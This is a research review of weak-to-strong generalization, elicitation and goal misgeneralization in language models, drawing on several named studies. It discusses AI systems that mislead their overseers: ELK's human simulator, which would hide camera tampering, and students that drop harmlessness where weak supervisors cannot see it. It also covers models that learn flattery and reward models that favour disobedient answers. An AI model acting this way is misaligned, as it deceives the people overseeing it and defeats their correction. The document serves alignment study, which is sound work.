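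The Qwen results also weaken an argument that Wen and colleagues made against contamination in their own work, which was that Llama's zero-shot accuracy on their tasks was close to guessing. If the memorization explanation of the Qwen results is right, a model can have the answers stored and still score poorly until training brings them out. Wen and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the data for the Claude assistant was not in the model's pretraining data.

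### When truth is not the most salient feature

In most of these tests, the question the experimenters wanted answered was the most obvious one to ask about the text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets where it was not in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested prompts and probes that used no correct labels for the task, including a probe trained on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

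In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school math problem. Canavan and colleagues added a line stating a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

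Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, almost every method's answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

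Canavan and colleagues asked models to spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data often would be. Each method's score was its chance of ranking a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the command data.

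They also mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math, so a supervisor could not have used that confidence to tell which answers to trust.

These experiments did not include finetuning or weak-to-strong training. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger model might follow the question in the prompt more closely. But the failures affected both an easy-to-hard method and the unsupervised methods, and ordinary features of text caused them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed where no correct labels exist.

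### Salient compared with what?

A defender of the benign reading can accept almost all of this. The first two premises predict that the tasks were salient before training, and finding that they were would support the whole view if the intended values are salient too. The Claude assistant did well when given only a brief description of such values.

This is a good reply to the charge that elicitation is a kind of cheating. If a model will reliably use a concept it already has, it doesn't matter that the trainers didn't teach it. The reply is less convincing as a prediction about new tasks, because a model can rely on a different concept even when the intended one is very salient. The models in the political test may have represented factual accuracy quite well, but their answers followed political leaning.

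The standard benchmarks mostly test concepts that are common in human writing, such as the sentiment of a review or the answer to a science question, and they rarely include a more prominent rival concept. Good results on them show that models readily use a familiar concept when it has little competition, but reveal little about what models do when a rival is more prominent. In superhuman work, the intended concept may never have been written down, and it would have to compete with popular beliefs about the subject.

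Weak labels can help by ruling out some of the things a student might learn instead of the truth. Suppose a supervisor judges political statements with 70% accuracy and makes errors unrelated to politics. A student that follows political leaning would match only about half of the labels, while one that follows the facts would match 70%, so training favors following the facts. Now suppose the supervisor always repeats the opinion of a professor who is right 70% of the time. The professor's opinion then matches every label, while the truth matches only 70%. If the professor's opinion is also more salient to the student than the truth, both the labels and the student's own biases favor that opinion over the truth.

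## When does a student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Most students in the weak-label experiments became more accurate than their supervisors, so they must have repeated only some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the failed-copying reading, they didn't repeat the rest because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. If so, students might copy human mistakes much more closely, because those may be easier to predict.

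### Answering a question or predicting a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. The system then takes the actions whose forecasts look best to human judges. But tampering with the camera could also produce a reassuring video, and the predictor needs some representation of the tampering to forecast that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to train a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions about what is really happening.

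Trainers could teach the reporter using simple cases in which people know what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on them. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

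If people consistently mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator matches the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues thought that training could tolerate a few such errors. For example, if a method needs only 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless. They also suggested penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and finding the few examples that most favor the human simulator so that people can relabel or discard them. They were more worried that training might produce the human simulator even from perfect labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) continues work on the problem of how to design an AI system that reports honestly on facts its user cannot observe.

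The weak labels in the OpenAI experiments were wrong 20% to 40% of the time on some tasks, and students still beat their supervisors. If those errors had been easy to predict, the students should have learned them, according to the human simulator argument.

### Signs of copying in the OpenAI experiments

With unlimited data and enough capacity, a naively finetuned student would reproduce its supervisor exactly, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. EleutherAI pointed out that a student can therefore beat its supervisor only if it is not too good at matching the supervisor's labels, which is what it is trained to do. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data, so they measured how far their students had moved toward exact imitation.

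The first measure was agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so higher agreement means the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

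Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor is right 70 times, the student is right 80 times, and they agree 80 times. Then both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15. The student corrected half of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, repeated the other half, and made 5 new ones.

A student can share its supervisor's mistakes without copying them, because some questions are hard for any model. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. On reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student was apparently learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. Such a decline usually comes from memorizing individual examples, but this student had not seen any example twice. When student and supervisor were closer in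 size, accuracy typically kept rising.

Stopping training at the student's most accurate point added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks. Finding that point requires correct labels, so supervisors without them could not use this method. They could instead stop when the student best matches a separate set of weak labels, but on the language tasks that recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. The gains from stopping at the most accurate point may also be slightly overstated, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favors those that are high by chance.

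Copying the supervisor's mistakes late in training explains only part of the poor result on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues combined stopping at the ideal point with extra training on the text of the conversations to make the task more salient. Together these raised the PGR to 30–40%, so most of the gap remained.

The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answers even when they differ from its supervisor's, reduced copying on the language tasks. It lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it answered correctly. On yes-or-no questions, this means the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

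### Different mistakes at the same error rate

To test whether the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to a model's internal representation of science questions. Each weak supervisor used only some of the features in the representation. The students could use all of their supervisors' features and more, so they could reproduce their supervisors' answers exactly. They did not improve substantially on those answers.

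Burns and colleagues then made the mistakes random while keeping the error rate the same, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they took a weak classifier's answers and flipped some of them at random. The student's accuracy was close to the weak classifier's accuracy before the flips. The student had averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, as theory predicts.

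They also varied the mistakes when finetuning whole language models. They started with correct labels and flipped enough to match a weak model's error rate. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. Students' results varied widely despite the same error rate.

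When the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved for a while before they began to learn the errors. They learned errors on the longest questions much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

A model needs enough examples to average out random mistakes in the labels. Wen and colleagues had to fit their labeled examples in a prompt, which had room for only about 160 on one task. This may be why random mistakes did more damage than the model's own mistakes when they compared the two. A model's own mistakes may also do less damage because it would probably have made many of them anyway.

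### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the most informative experiment, Burns and colleagues ended every question with the weak supervisor's view, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the weak labels perfectly just by repeating that view.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
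|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but most of its benefit disappeared. This may be because the method gives the student's own answers little weight early in training, so a student that learns to copy during that period is later rewarded for being confident in copied answers.

The questions and the supervisor's mistakes had not changed, so the correct answers should have been about as salient as before. Salience alone therefore did not stop the students from copying the mistakes, which is what we would expect if the failed-copying reading is right.

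But the test is too extreme to rule out a lean toward the truth. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, ten misleading labels canceled starting odds of 1,000 to 1. A training set with thousands of weak labels contains hundreds of wrong ones, so even a student with a strong lean would end up copying the errors. The experiment does rule out a lean strong enough to survive any amount of predictable error, and someone would need to assume a lean that strong to disregard the kind of mistakes supervisors make.

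### Are human mistakes easier to predict?

Human mistakes are probably easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's mistakes, though harder than an answer written into the prompt. A strong model's pretraining includes little that would help it predict the errors of a particular small model, but it includes an enormous amount of writing by people who are misinformed, in a hurry or easily flattered. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and they warn that this may make their own results too optimistic.

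One finding from Burns and colleagues suggests that the problem may be less serious. Larger students consistently repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and were trained without early stopping. If copying depended only on capacity, the larger students should have repeated more of them. Earlier studies of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, similarly found that models are surprisingly bad at this even when they have enough capacity.

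This trend is good evidence that making a student larger does not by itself make it better at copying its supervisor. But a larger student may be better at the task without being any better at predicting a small model. With a human supervisor, it would probably improve at both, because it learns about the world and about people's mistakes from the same pretraining data. We can't tell from the results with small-model supervisors which ability would grow faster, or which one finetuning would draw on.

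The trend also depends on how much the students trained. Accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. A large student may share few of its supervisor's mistakes at first and pick up more as it trains. If so, it could repeat few mistakes after a short training run but many more after a longer one with more weak labels.

### When models make similar mistakes

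Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the similarity between two models predicts how much one gains from the other's labels. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to its answers.

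Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 of the OpenAI language tasks. They measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before the student trained on the supervisor's labels. Students that were more similar to their supervisors improved less (correlation −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between student and supervisor. After adjusting for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

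This fits the idea that students correct fewer of their supervisor's mistakes when they tend to make the same ones, but another explanation is that a supervisor that differs from its student may also know things the student doesn't. To separate the two effects, Goel and colleagues compared each student with its strong ceiling, the same model trained on correct labels. The student was right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, so it repeated about 28% of these avoidable mistakes. It was right 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong.

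Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it may be chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. But if Goel and colleagues are partly right, following the supervisor helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a method that only discourages agreement with the supervisor could also discard its useful corrections. The students in this experiment trained with the confidence loss, and naively finetuned students might have copied more.

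The researchers also compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is consistent with the finding that larger students copy small supervisors less, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while the OpenAI students were often much more capable than their supervisors.

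The trend is a problem for plans in which each model supervises a slightly more capable successor. If the two share most of their mistakes, the successor has less chance of correcting them. Using another model to check the answers may not solve this. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge could therefore miss the mistakes it shares with a student.

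These results are all correlations. To show that similarity itself reduces the gain, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

### People as the weak supervisors

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained three small models to predict the moves in human chess games. Each model learned only from games between players rated no higher than a set cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the model capped at 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

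The models that surpassed the players they learned from did so only when they almost always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six mistakes. A model that plays each move as often as the players do will be right 40% of the time, but it will be right every time if it always plays the most common move.

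This works like a majority vote, and it fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the model that always chooses the most common move makes it every time, and does worse there than the average player. Zhang and colleagues proved that the improvement is possible when mistakes vary enough, and suggested that the third model's data lacked this variety.

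So a model can outperform its human supervisors even when it predicts them accurately, because it can leave out mistakes that only some of them make. The chess models had no pretraining, so an existing tendency to play well cannot explain their gains. Their lack of pretraining also makes them little help in predicting whether a pretrained model would copy mistakes that most people share, such as overlooking a security hole that nearly every reviewer misses.

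Wen and colleagues asked a pretrained model to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. Its prompt included 48 training examples labeled by five people. The model did worse with these labels than with correct ones. Only 53.8% of the human labels were correct, barely better than guessing. The model may have copied a human misconception about how men and women write, or the labels may have been too noisy to show it what the task was.

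Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models. Researchers could ask the children questions with known answers, finetune models of several sizes on the children's answers, and count how many of the children's mistakes each model repeats. If larger models repeated more of them, then the trend seen with small-model supervisors, in which larger students copy fewer mistakes, would not hold for human supervisors.

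## Do the results hold when the target is a value judgment?

The fourth premise of the benign reading extends the results from tasks like chess and arithmetic, where the right answer does not depend on anyone's values, to what people want from an AI system. Researchers have tested this with moral classification, preference judgment and conduct. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a fake letter of recommendation. To test moral classification, researchers ask the model whether forging such a letter is wrong. To test preference judgment, they show it two replies to the user and ask which one people would prefer. To test conduct, they make the request and look at what the model writes. A model, like a person, can answer the moral question correctly and still forge the letter.

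### Moral and safety questions with known answers

Most of the weak-to-strong evidence about values comes from classification. Four of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used belong to ETHICS, a collection of questions about everyday morality. The questions in one dataset are about whether an excuse is valid, in another whether a statement is just, and in a third whether a judgment of someone's character fits a short scenario. The fourth covers utilitarianism. The plots omit the datasets' names for confidentiality and number them in random order, so readers can't tell how well students did on ethics or whether they gained as much there as on other subjects.

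EleutherAI's replication names its datasets, but three of the four ETHICS datasets were uninformative. On those three, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUC above 0.999, so they almost always ranked a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The models could probably predict the labels, in the form EleutherAI used, from something simpler than morality, since a supervisor with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have nearly perfect moral judgment. The student beat its supervisor on the fourth ETHICS dataset.

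Two of the three tasks in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* are classification tasks, although the paper was meant to go beyond classification. In the safety task, a small version of GPT-2 labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, and a medium-sized version learned from those labels. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 18%. Having several supervisors vote on the labels raised the student's score by only 0.4 points, and the PGR fell to 17%. The unsafe prompts came from existing collections, while ChatGPT wrote many of the safe ones, so a model could have learned to tell them apart partly by writing style.

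In the legal task, models judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student did better than its supervisor here too, but the task tests reading more than values.

Even a perfect score on moral classification would show only that a model has learned what people consider wrong. This is a fact about people, and pretraining data contain many examples of it. The first premise of the benign reading requires that models have this knowledge, but a system would also need it to hide its misconduct.

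### Why students do badly at predicting preferences

Judging preferences is closer to how developers align assistants than the other tasks in the OpenAI experiments, and naive finetuning recovered the least there, about 10% of the gap. But those tasks differed in many ways besides their subject. Jeon and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. With the same supervisor, their Qwen student recovered 53% of the gap for familiar product reviews but 23% for harmless responses. The gains on preferences therefore seem smaller, although one pair of models and two datasets can't show how general the difference is.

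Even if human preferences are noisy, random noise in the test labels cannot by itself lower the PGR. Suppose the supervisor picks the truly better response 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, so the PGR is 0.5. If labelers reverse 20% of the test comparisons at random, the measured scores become 62%, 68% and 74%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the student still closes half of it, so the noise only makes the PGR less precise. Noise in the training labels hurts the ceiling model as well as the supervisor, so it does not obviously lower the PGR either.

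Low salience is a more plausible explanation. Extra training meant to make the task more salient raised the PGR on reward modeling, though most of the gap remained.

The target may also partly reflect the labelers' taste. Labelers may share habits, such as favoring a certain length or tone, that have little to do with how good a response is. The ceiling model can learn these habits from their labels, but a student can't infer them from a general idea of quality, and a weak supervisor's labels convey them poorly. A student could therefore judge responses sensibly and still score well below the ceiling.

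One result from Le and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested a method called SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label. A Llama student trained this way on one helpfulness dataset was 15.67 points less accurate than its supervisor on that dataset, but 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate on two other helpfulness datasets. Reasoning from principles may have made the student worse at matching the preferences specific to the first dataset but better at judging helpfulness in general. The supervisor was also easier to beat on the other two datasets because it had been trained on the first.

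In contrast, the best methods found by automated researchers suggest that the student could learn most of what the ceiling model had learned about a different set of chat preferences, even allowing for these AI agents' tuning on the test set.

If people's preferences have low salience, that counts against the benign reading, which needs intended values to be easy to elicit. If what the students fail to learn is mostly taste, the low PGR is weaker evidence about values than it seems, since developers don't want an assistant to learn their labelers' quirks. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having many people label each comparison and scoring the students separately on comparisons where nearly everyone agrees. On those, students should recover much more of the gap if taste is the problem, but still do badly if low salience is.

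### What reward models learn from correct labels

Weak labels make it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the supervisor or from the student's own tendencies. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) removed the weak supervisor by training reward models on comparisons with reliable labels, then tested them on different kinds of comparisons. The target was always instruction-following, meaning the model should prefer the response that does what the instruction asks. They chose this target because a developer could in principle specify other values through instructions, for example by telling an assistant to help unless a request is harmful.

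Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test datasets. Some pairs cover very different subjects, such as Python programming and US history, and six go from easy to hard problems of the same type. Other pairs test for a suspected failure, using examples they wrote or collected in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding agreeable or giving a true answer.

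Their main measure is elicitation:

elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / accuracy after training on the test task

The denominator estimates what the model is capable of. Guessing gets half of the comparisons right, so a model that learned nothing would still have an elicitation of at least 50%.

LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023, did well when the training and test data were far apart only in subject or difficulty. After training on programming, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. That is 87% of the accuracy implied for training on history itself (about 97%), a ratio called elicitation. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones, but Clymer and colleagues call this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another.

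On the probing datasets, however, the trained models often preferred disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and to avoid capital letters, but it adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models also favored accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Larger models did better across distant topics but, on average, not on the probing datasets.

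To find out what the models had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared them with an untrained rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the base model as text. Across the test datasets, the trained LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70% of comparisons but chose the response that correctly followed instructions on only 66%.

The model might have learned to prefer predictable responses as a shortcut, because the correct responses in its training data were usually the more predictable ones. If so, it should have made the shortcut's mistakes most often when the shortcut had worked best in training, but this correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more salient to the model, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

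This result is a problem for the third premise of the benign reading. The labels contained no supervisor errors to copy, but the model still learned something other than the intended function when the training data didn't rule it out. However, training on at most 650 examples of the test task brought accuracy close to 100% on most datasets. The models could usually learn the right distinction quickly when trained on it directly, although some of that training may have taught them new facts or shortcuts.

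Clymer and colleagues also selected 15 of the hardest pairs as a benchmark for better training methods. The best method, which reads the answer from the model's internal representations, did little better than guessing, or worse, on 6 of them. They picked these pairs partly because ordinary finetuning failed on them, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often such failures occur. LLaMA-30B is also an old model, and newer ones may handle these particular traps better. Developers would still have to think of a trap before they could test for it or add examples that rule it out.

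### A student with a second objective

Real assistants have to satisfy several values at once, and these can conflict. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student in such a conflict compromises on one of them where its supervisor would notice. The supervisor can catch and correct a loss of harmlessness on questions it understands, but would miss one on questions it doesn't.

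A weak model trained on correct labels taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses, using 4,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues trained each student under three conditions:

- With no conflict, it learned only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels.
- With an explicit conflict, it also earned a reward for leaning further toward the harmful response whenever it already favored that response.
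- With an implicit conflict, it also trained on 4,000 human comparisons about helpfulness.

They then counted the test questions that the student answered correctly without a conflict but got wrong with one. They treated a model as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their deception score is:

deception score = correct answers lost where the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't / all correct answers lost

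If a student loses 100 correct answers because of a conflict, and 30 of them are on questions that the strong model can answer but the weak one can't, the score is 0.3. With reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose when the student was stronger or the supervisor weaker. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to generate preferred responses, and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

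The experimenters built the conflict into the experiment. In the explicit condition they rewarded harmful choices, and the student, as expected, made more of them. That condition can't show that a student would develop such behavior by itself. The helpfulness condition is less artificial, because developers do train assistants to be both helpful and harmless.

Another, simpler explanation is that the student loses answers where its supervisor was unsure because the supervision was weakest there. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure of one harmless answer and 55% sure of another, and the student learns to give them 88% and 58%. If the second objective lowers both by 10 points, to 78% and 48%, only the second answer flips. This doesn't require the student to have learned anything about what its supervisor doesn't know.

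Yang and colleagues considered a related explanation, that stronger students know the answers to more of the questions their supervisors don't know. They found that the deception score grew faster than the share of such questions, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But weak supervision could also produce this faster growth. If losses are twice as common as average where the supervisor is unsure, each percentage point of growth in that share adds about two points to the score.

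Keeping only the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not lower the scores. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of some deeper mechanism, but the filtering also left the student with no harmlessness labels on the difficult questions to oppose the second objective. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model consistently lowered the scores, but not to zero.

They also compared students trained on weak labels alone with the same models trained on correct labels, and found a similar pattern even when no objectives conflicted. They acknowledge that wrong labels could explain this just as well as deception could. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) nevertheless refers to weak-to-strong deception as real. The experiments support a more modest but still worrying claim that when objectives compete, a student can lose much of its harmlessness where its supervisor is least able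 to detect the loss.

### What the models write and decide

An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee that an assistant trained with it will behave well. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, but training pushes the assistant toward whatever responses the reward model scores highly. If a reward model is right 95% of the time but overrates flattery, the assistant can learn to flatter. Burns and colleagues did not train assistants against their reward models, and they list how well such models would hold up under that training as an open question. Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used for training would have to generalize well in the worst case.

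In the toxicity task of *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, models continued sentences from the web, and an automatic tool scored the continuations for toxicity. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200, where lower is better. The study reports a PGR of 37%, but that is the share of the gap that the student failed to close. Its own formula gives (0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200), or 63%. This is a larger gain than in the safety task, but toxicity is a superficial trait and the models were very small. In one example from the safety task, the supervisor and the student both failed to recognize an unsafe prompt and answered it.

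Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) report a more favorable result in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, to produce the kind of response the small model had labeled as better. The small model's labels mostly worked better than human labels on the same comparisons, both for harmlessness and for the two kinds of data together. Keeping only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about worked better still, including for helpfulness.

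Their full method keeps every label but weights it by confidence:

weight = 2 × (probability of the preferred response − 0.5)

A label that the small model gives with 90% probability gets a weight of 0.8, and one it gives with 55% gets 0.1. With human labels for only 20% of the data, training with these weights outperformed standard training on all the human labels. A small model that has learned from thousands of comparisons may average out individual labelers' mistakes, and its confidence is higher in the clear cases. That would make weak supervision practical for ordinary preferences.

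The evidence has some weaknesses. Another reward model judged the responses, and each result comes from a single training run. The score was how often a trained model's response beat that of a model from an earlier stage of training. That earlier stage differed between students with weak labels and students with human labels, so the two groups may have been compared against models of different strength. Beating noisy human labels is also different from doing well on questions that people can't judge.

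Some values don't improve as a model becomes more accurate. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested fairness, robustness and privacy in the Pythia family of language models. Their fairness test required a model to give favorable predictions equally often to two groups, such as men and women. Getting better at predicting the labels doesn't necessarily make a student fairer in this sense, because favorable labels may be more common in one group.

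In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, naive finetuning brought only limited improvements in fairness, robustness and privacy. Fairness and robustness improved consistently when the researchers added a term for the property to the training of both supervisor and student. Even then, privacy, meaning that a model should reveal almost nothing about any single training example, showed no sign of carrying over from supervisor to student. The gains in fairness and robustness are useful, but they are not default generalization, because the researchers had to specify the value and train for it directly.

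The Claude assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human preference labels is still the best favorable evidence about conduct, although a reward model scored it too. Students seem to inherit or improve on their supervisors' standards for the traits that such scores can detect. These studies did not measure whether a student would still refuse to forge the letter if forging it were the easiest way to finish a task.

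## Do goals generalize as abilities do?

A system's goal here is whatever its behavior steers toward across many situations. An assistant that forged a letter to finish a task would be pursuing something its trainers didn't intend, even if it knew that forgery is wrong. The benign reading holds only if goals carry over to new situations about as well as abilities do. Researchers were already debating whether they would before the first weak-to-strong experiments.

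### Why a slightly wrong goal might stay wrong

Soares (2022) predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that once AI systems work really well in domains far beyond their training, their alignment will not carry over as their abilities do. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues for a similar view in detail. It came from a forum discussion of alignment plans that depend on good behavior carrying over to unfamiliar cases but don't explain why it would.

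According to the essay, general ability lowers almost any training loss. Training never works quite as its designers imagine, because labels contain mistakes, software has bugs and models find strategies that nobody considered, but models still gain ability. Designers who meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally loaded the Spanish Wikipedia might still get a model that knows more than before, and a model that cheats on a well-built test may have to become cleverer to do it. Teaching a model a particular goal requires much more precise training. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere model scores worse than one that flatters them, so training selects against the intended goal even on familiar cases.

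After training, feedback from the world keeps correcting a model's abilities. In the essay's example, a model learns a general method for calculating logarithms, but a quirk in its training data also teaches it the false rule that the answers almost always start with a 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation works badly. The model looks for the error, finds the wrong logarithm, and recalculates it without the rule. It does this without a trainer's help because the mistake interferes with what it is trying to do.

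A model might learn to be nice but also learn to make people dependent on it, because flattering the raters scored well. It may notice this tendency, but the tendency doesn't make a program crash. Whether the model tries to change depends on its existing goals, which include this tendency. The essay compares this with human evolution. People try to calm themselves before a math test because the adrenaline that helped their ancestors escape tigers now hinders something they want. They feel no similar need to give up condoms, although evolution made sex enjoyable because it led to children.

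Feedback corrects errors in ability less reliably than the logarithm example suggests. It corrected that error because the simulation gave visibly bad results. A mistake in judging whether a million-line program is safe might have no visible effect for years, so a model could keep it as long as it would keep a wrong goal. Even when a model finds an error, it may have to find it again in its next task if its weights no longer change. The contrast between abilities and goals is therefore greatest for work with quick results, such as programming, and smaller for work that neither the model nor its supervisors can check.

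### The reply from human values in text

Human writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and law, and a model can't predict it well without learning what people value. The model therefore learns human values in pretraining the same way it learns other facts. If it has a wrong idea of what people find cruel, it makes worse predictions, and training corrects it. Trainers then only have to connect the model's behavior to a concept it already has. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews an essay in which Beren Millidge makes the stronger claim that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities.

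The reply succeeds only if it shows that training ties a model's conduct to what is good rather than to what graders reward. It must also show that this connection holds in unfamiliar situations, after further training, and when misconduct would finish the task faster.

If the connection were strong enough, a model could even correct its own goals. If it wanted to have the values its trainers intended, it could ask or read to find out where its own differed, and it would treat the difference as an error, like the wrong logarithm. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts this possibility but points out that trainers would first have to instill that desire so cleanly that it dominated the model's decisions.

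*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision. While people keep watching and retraining a system, they can correct its goals much as feedback from the world corrects its abilities, but they can't once it acts alone.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more modest case for optimism. Image classifiers sort pictures differently from people and make mistakes no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, if today's assistants behave well in new situations because of a mix of strange drives, more powerful ones might too. This argument requires only that a model keep behaving well, not that it have the right concept of good conduct. Because it extrapolates from current behavior, it is weakened by experiments in which models stop behaving well.

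### The agent that ran past the coin

A video game experiment provides a clear example of ability carrying over without the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. The game constantly generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

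When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it apparently pursues a different objective. If the agent had just stumbled into enemies, its abilities would have failed to generalize instead.

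We can use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from the paths it takes. But on training levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent whose goal is the coin takes the same path as one whose goal is to reach that end, so even thousands of perfect runs don't change the odds between the two goals.

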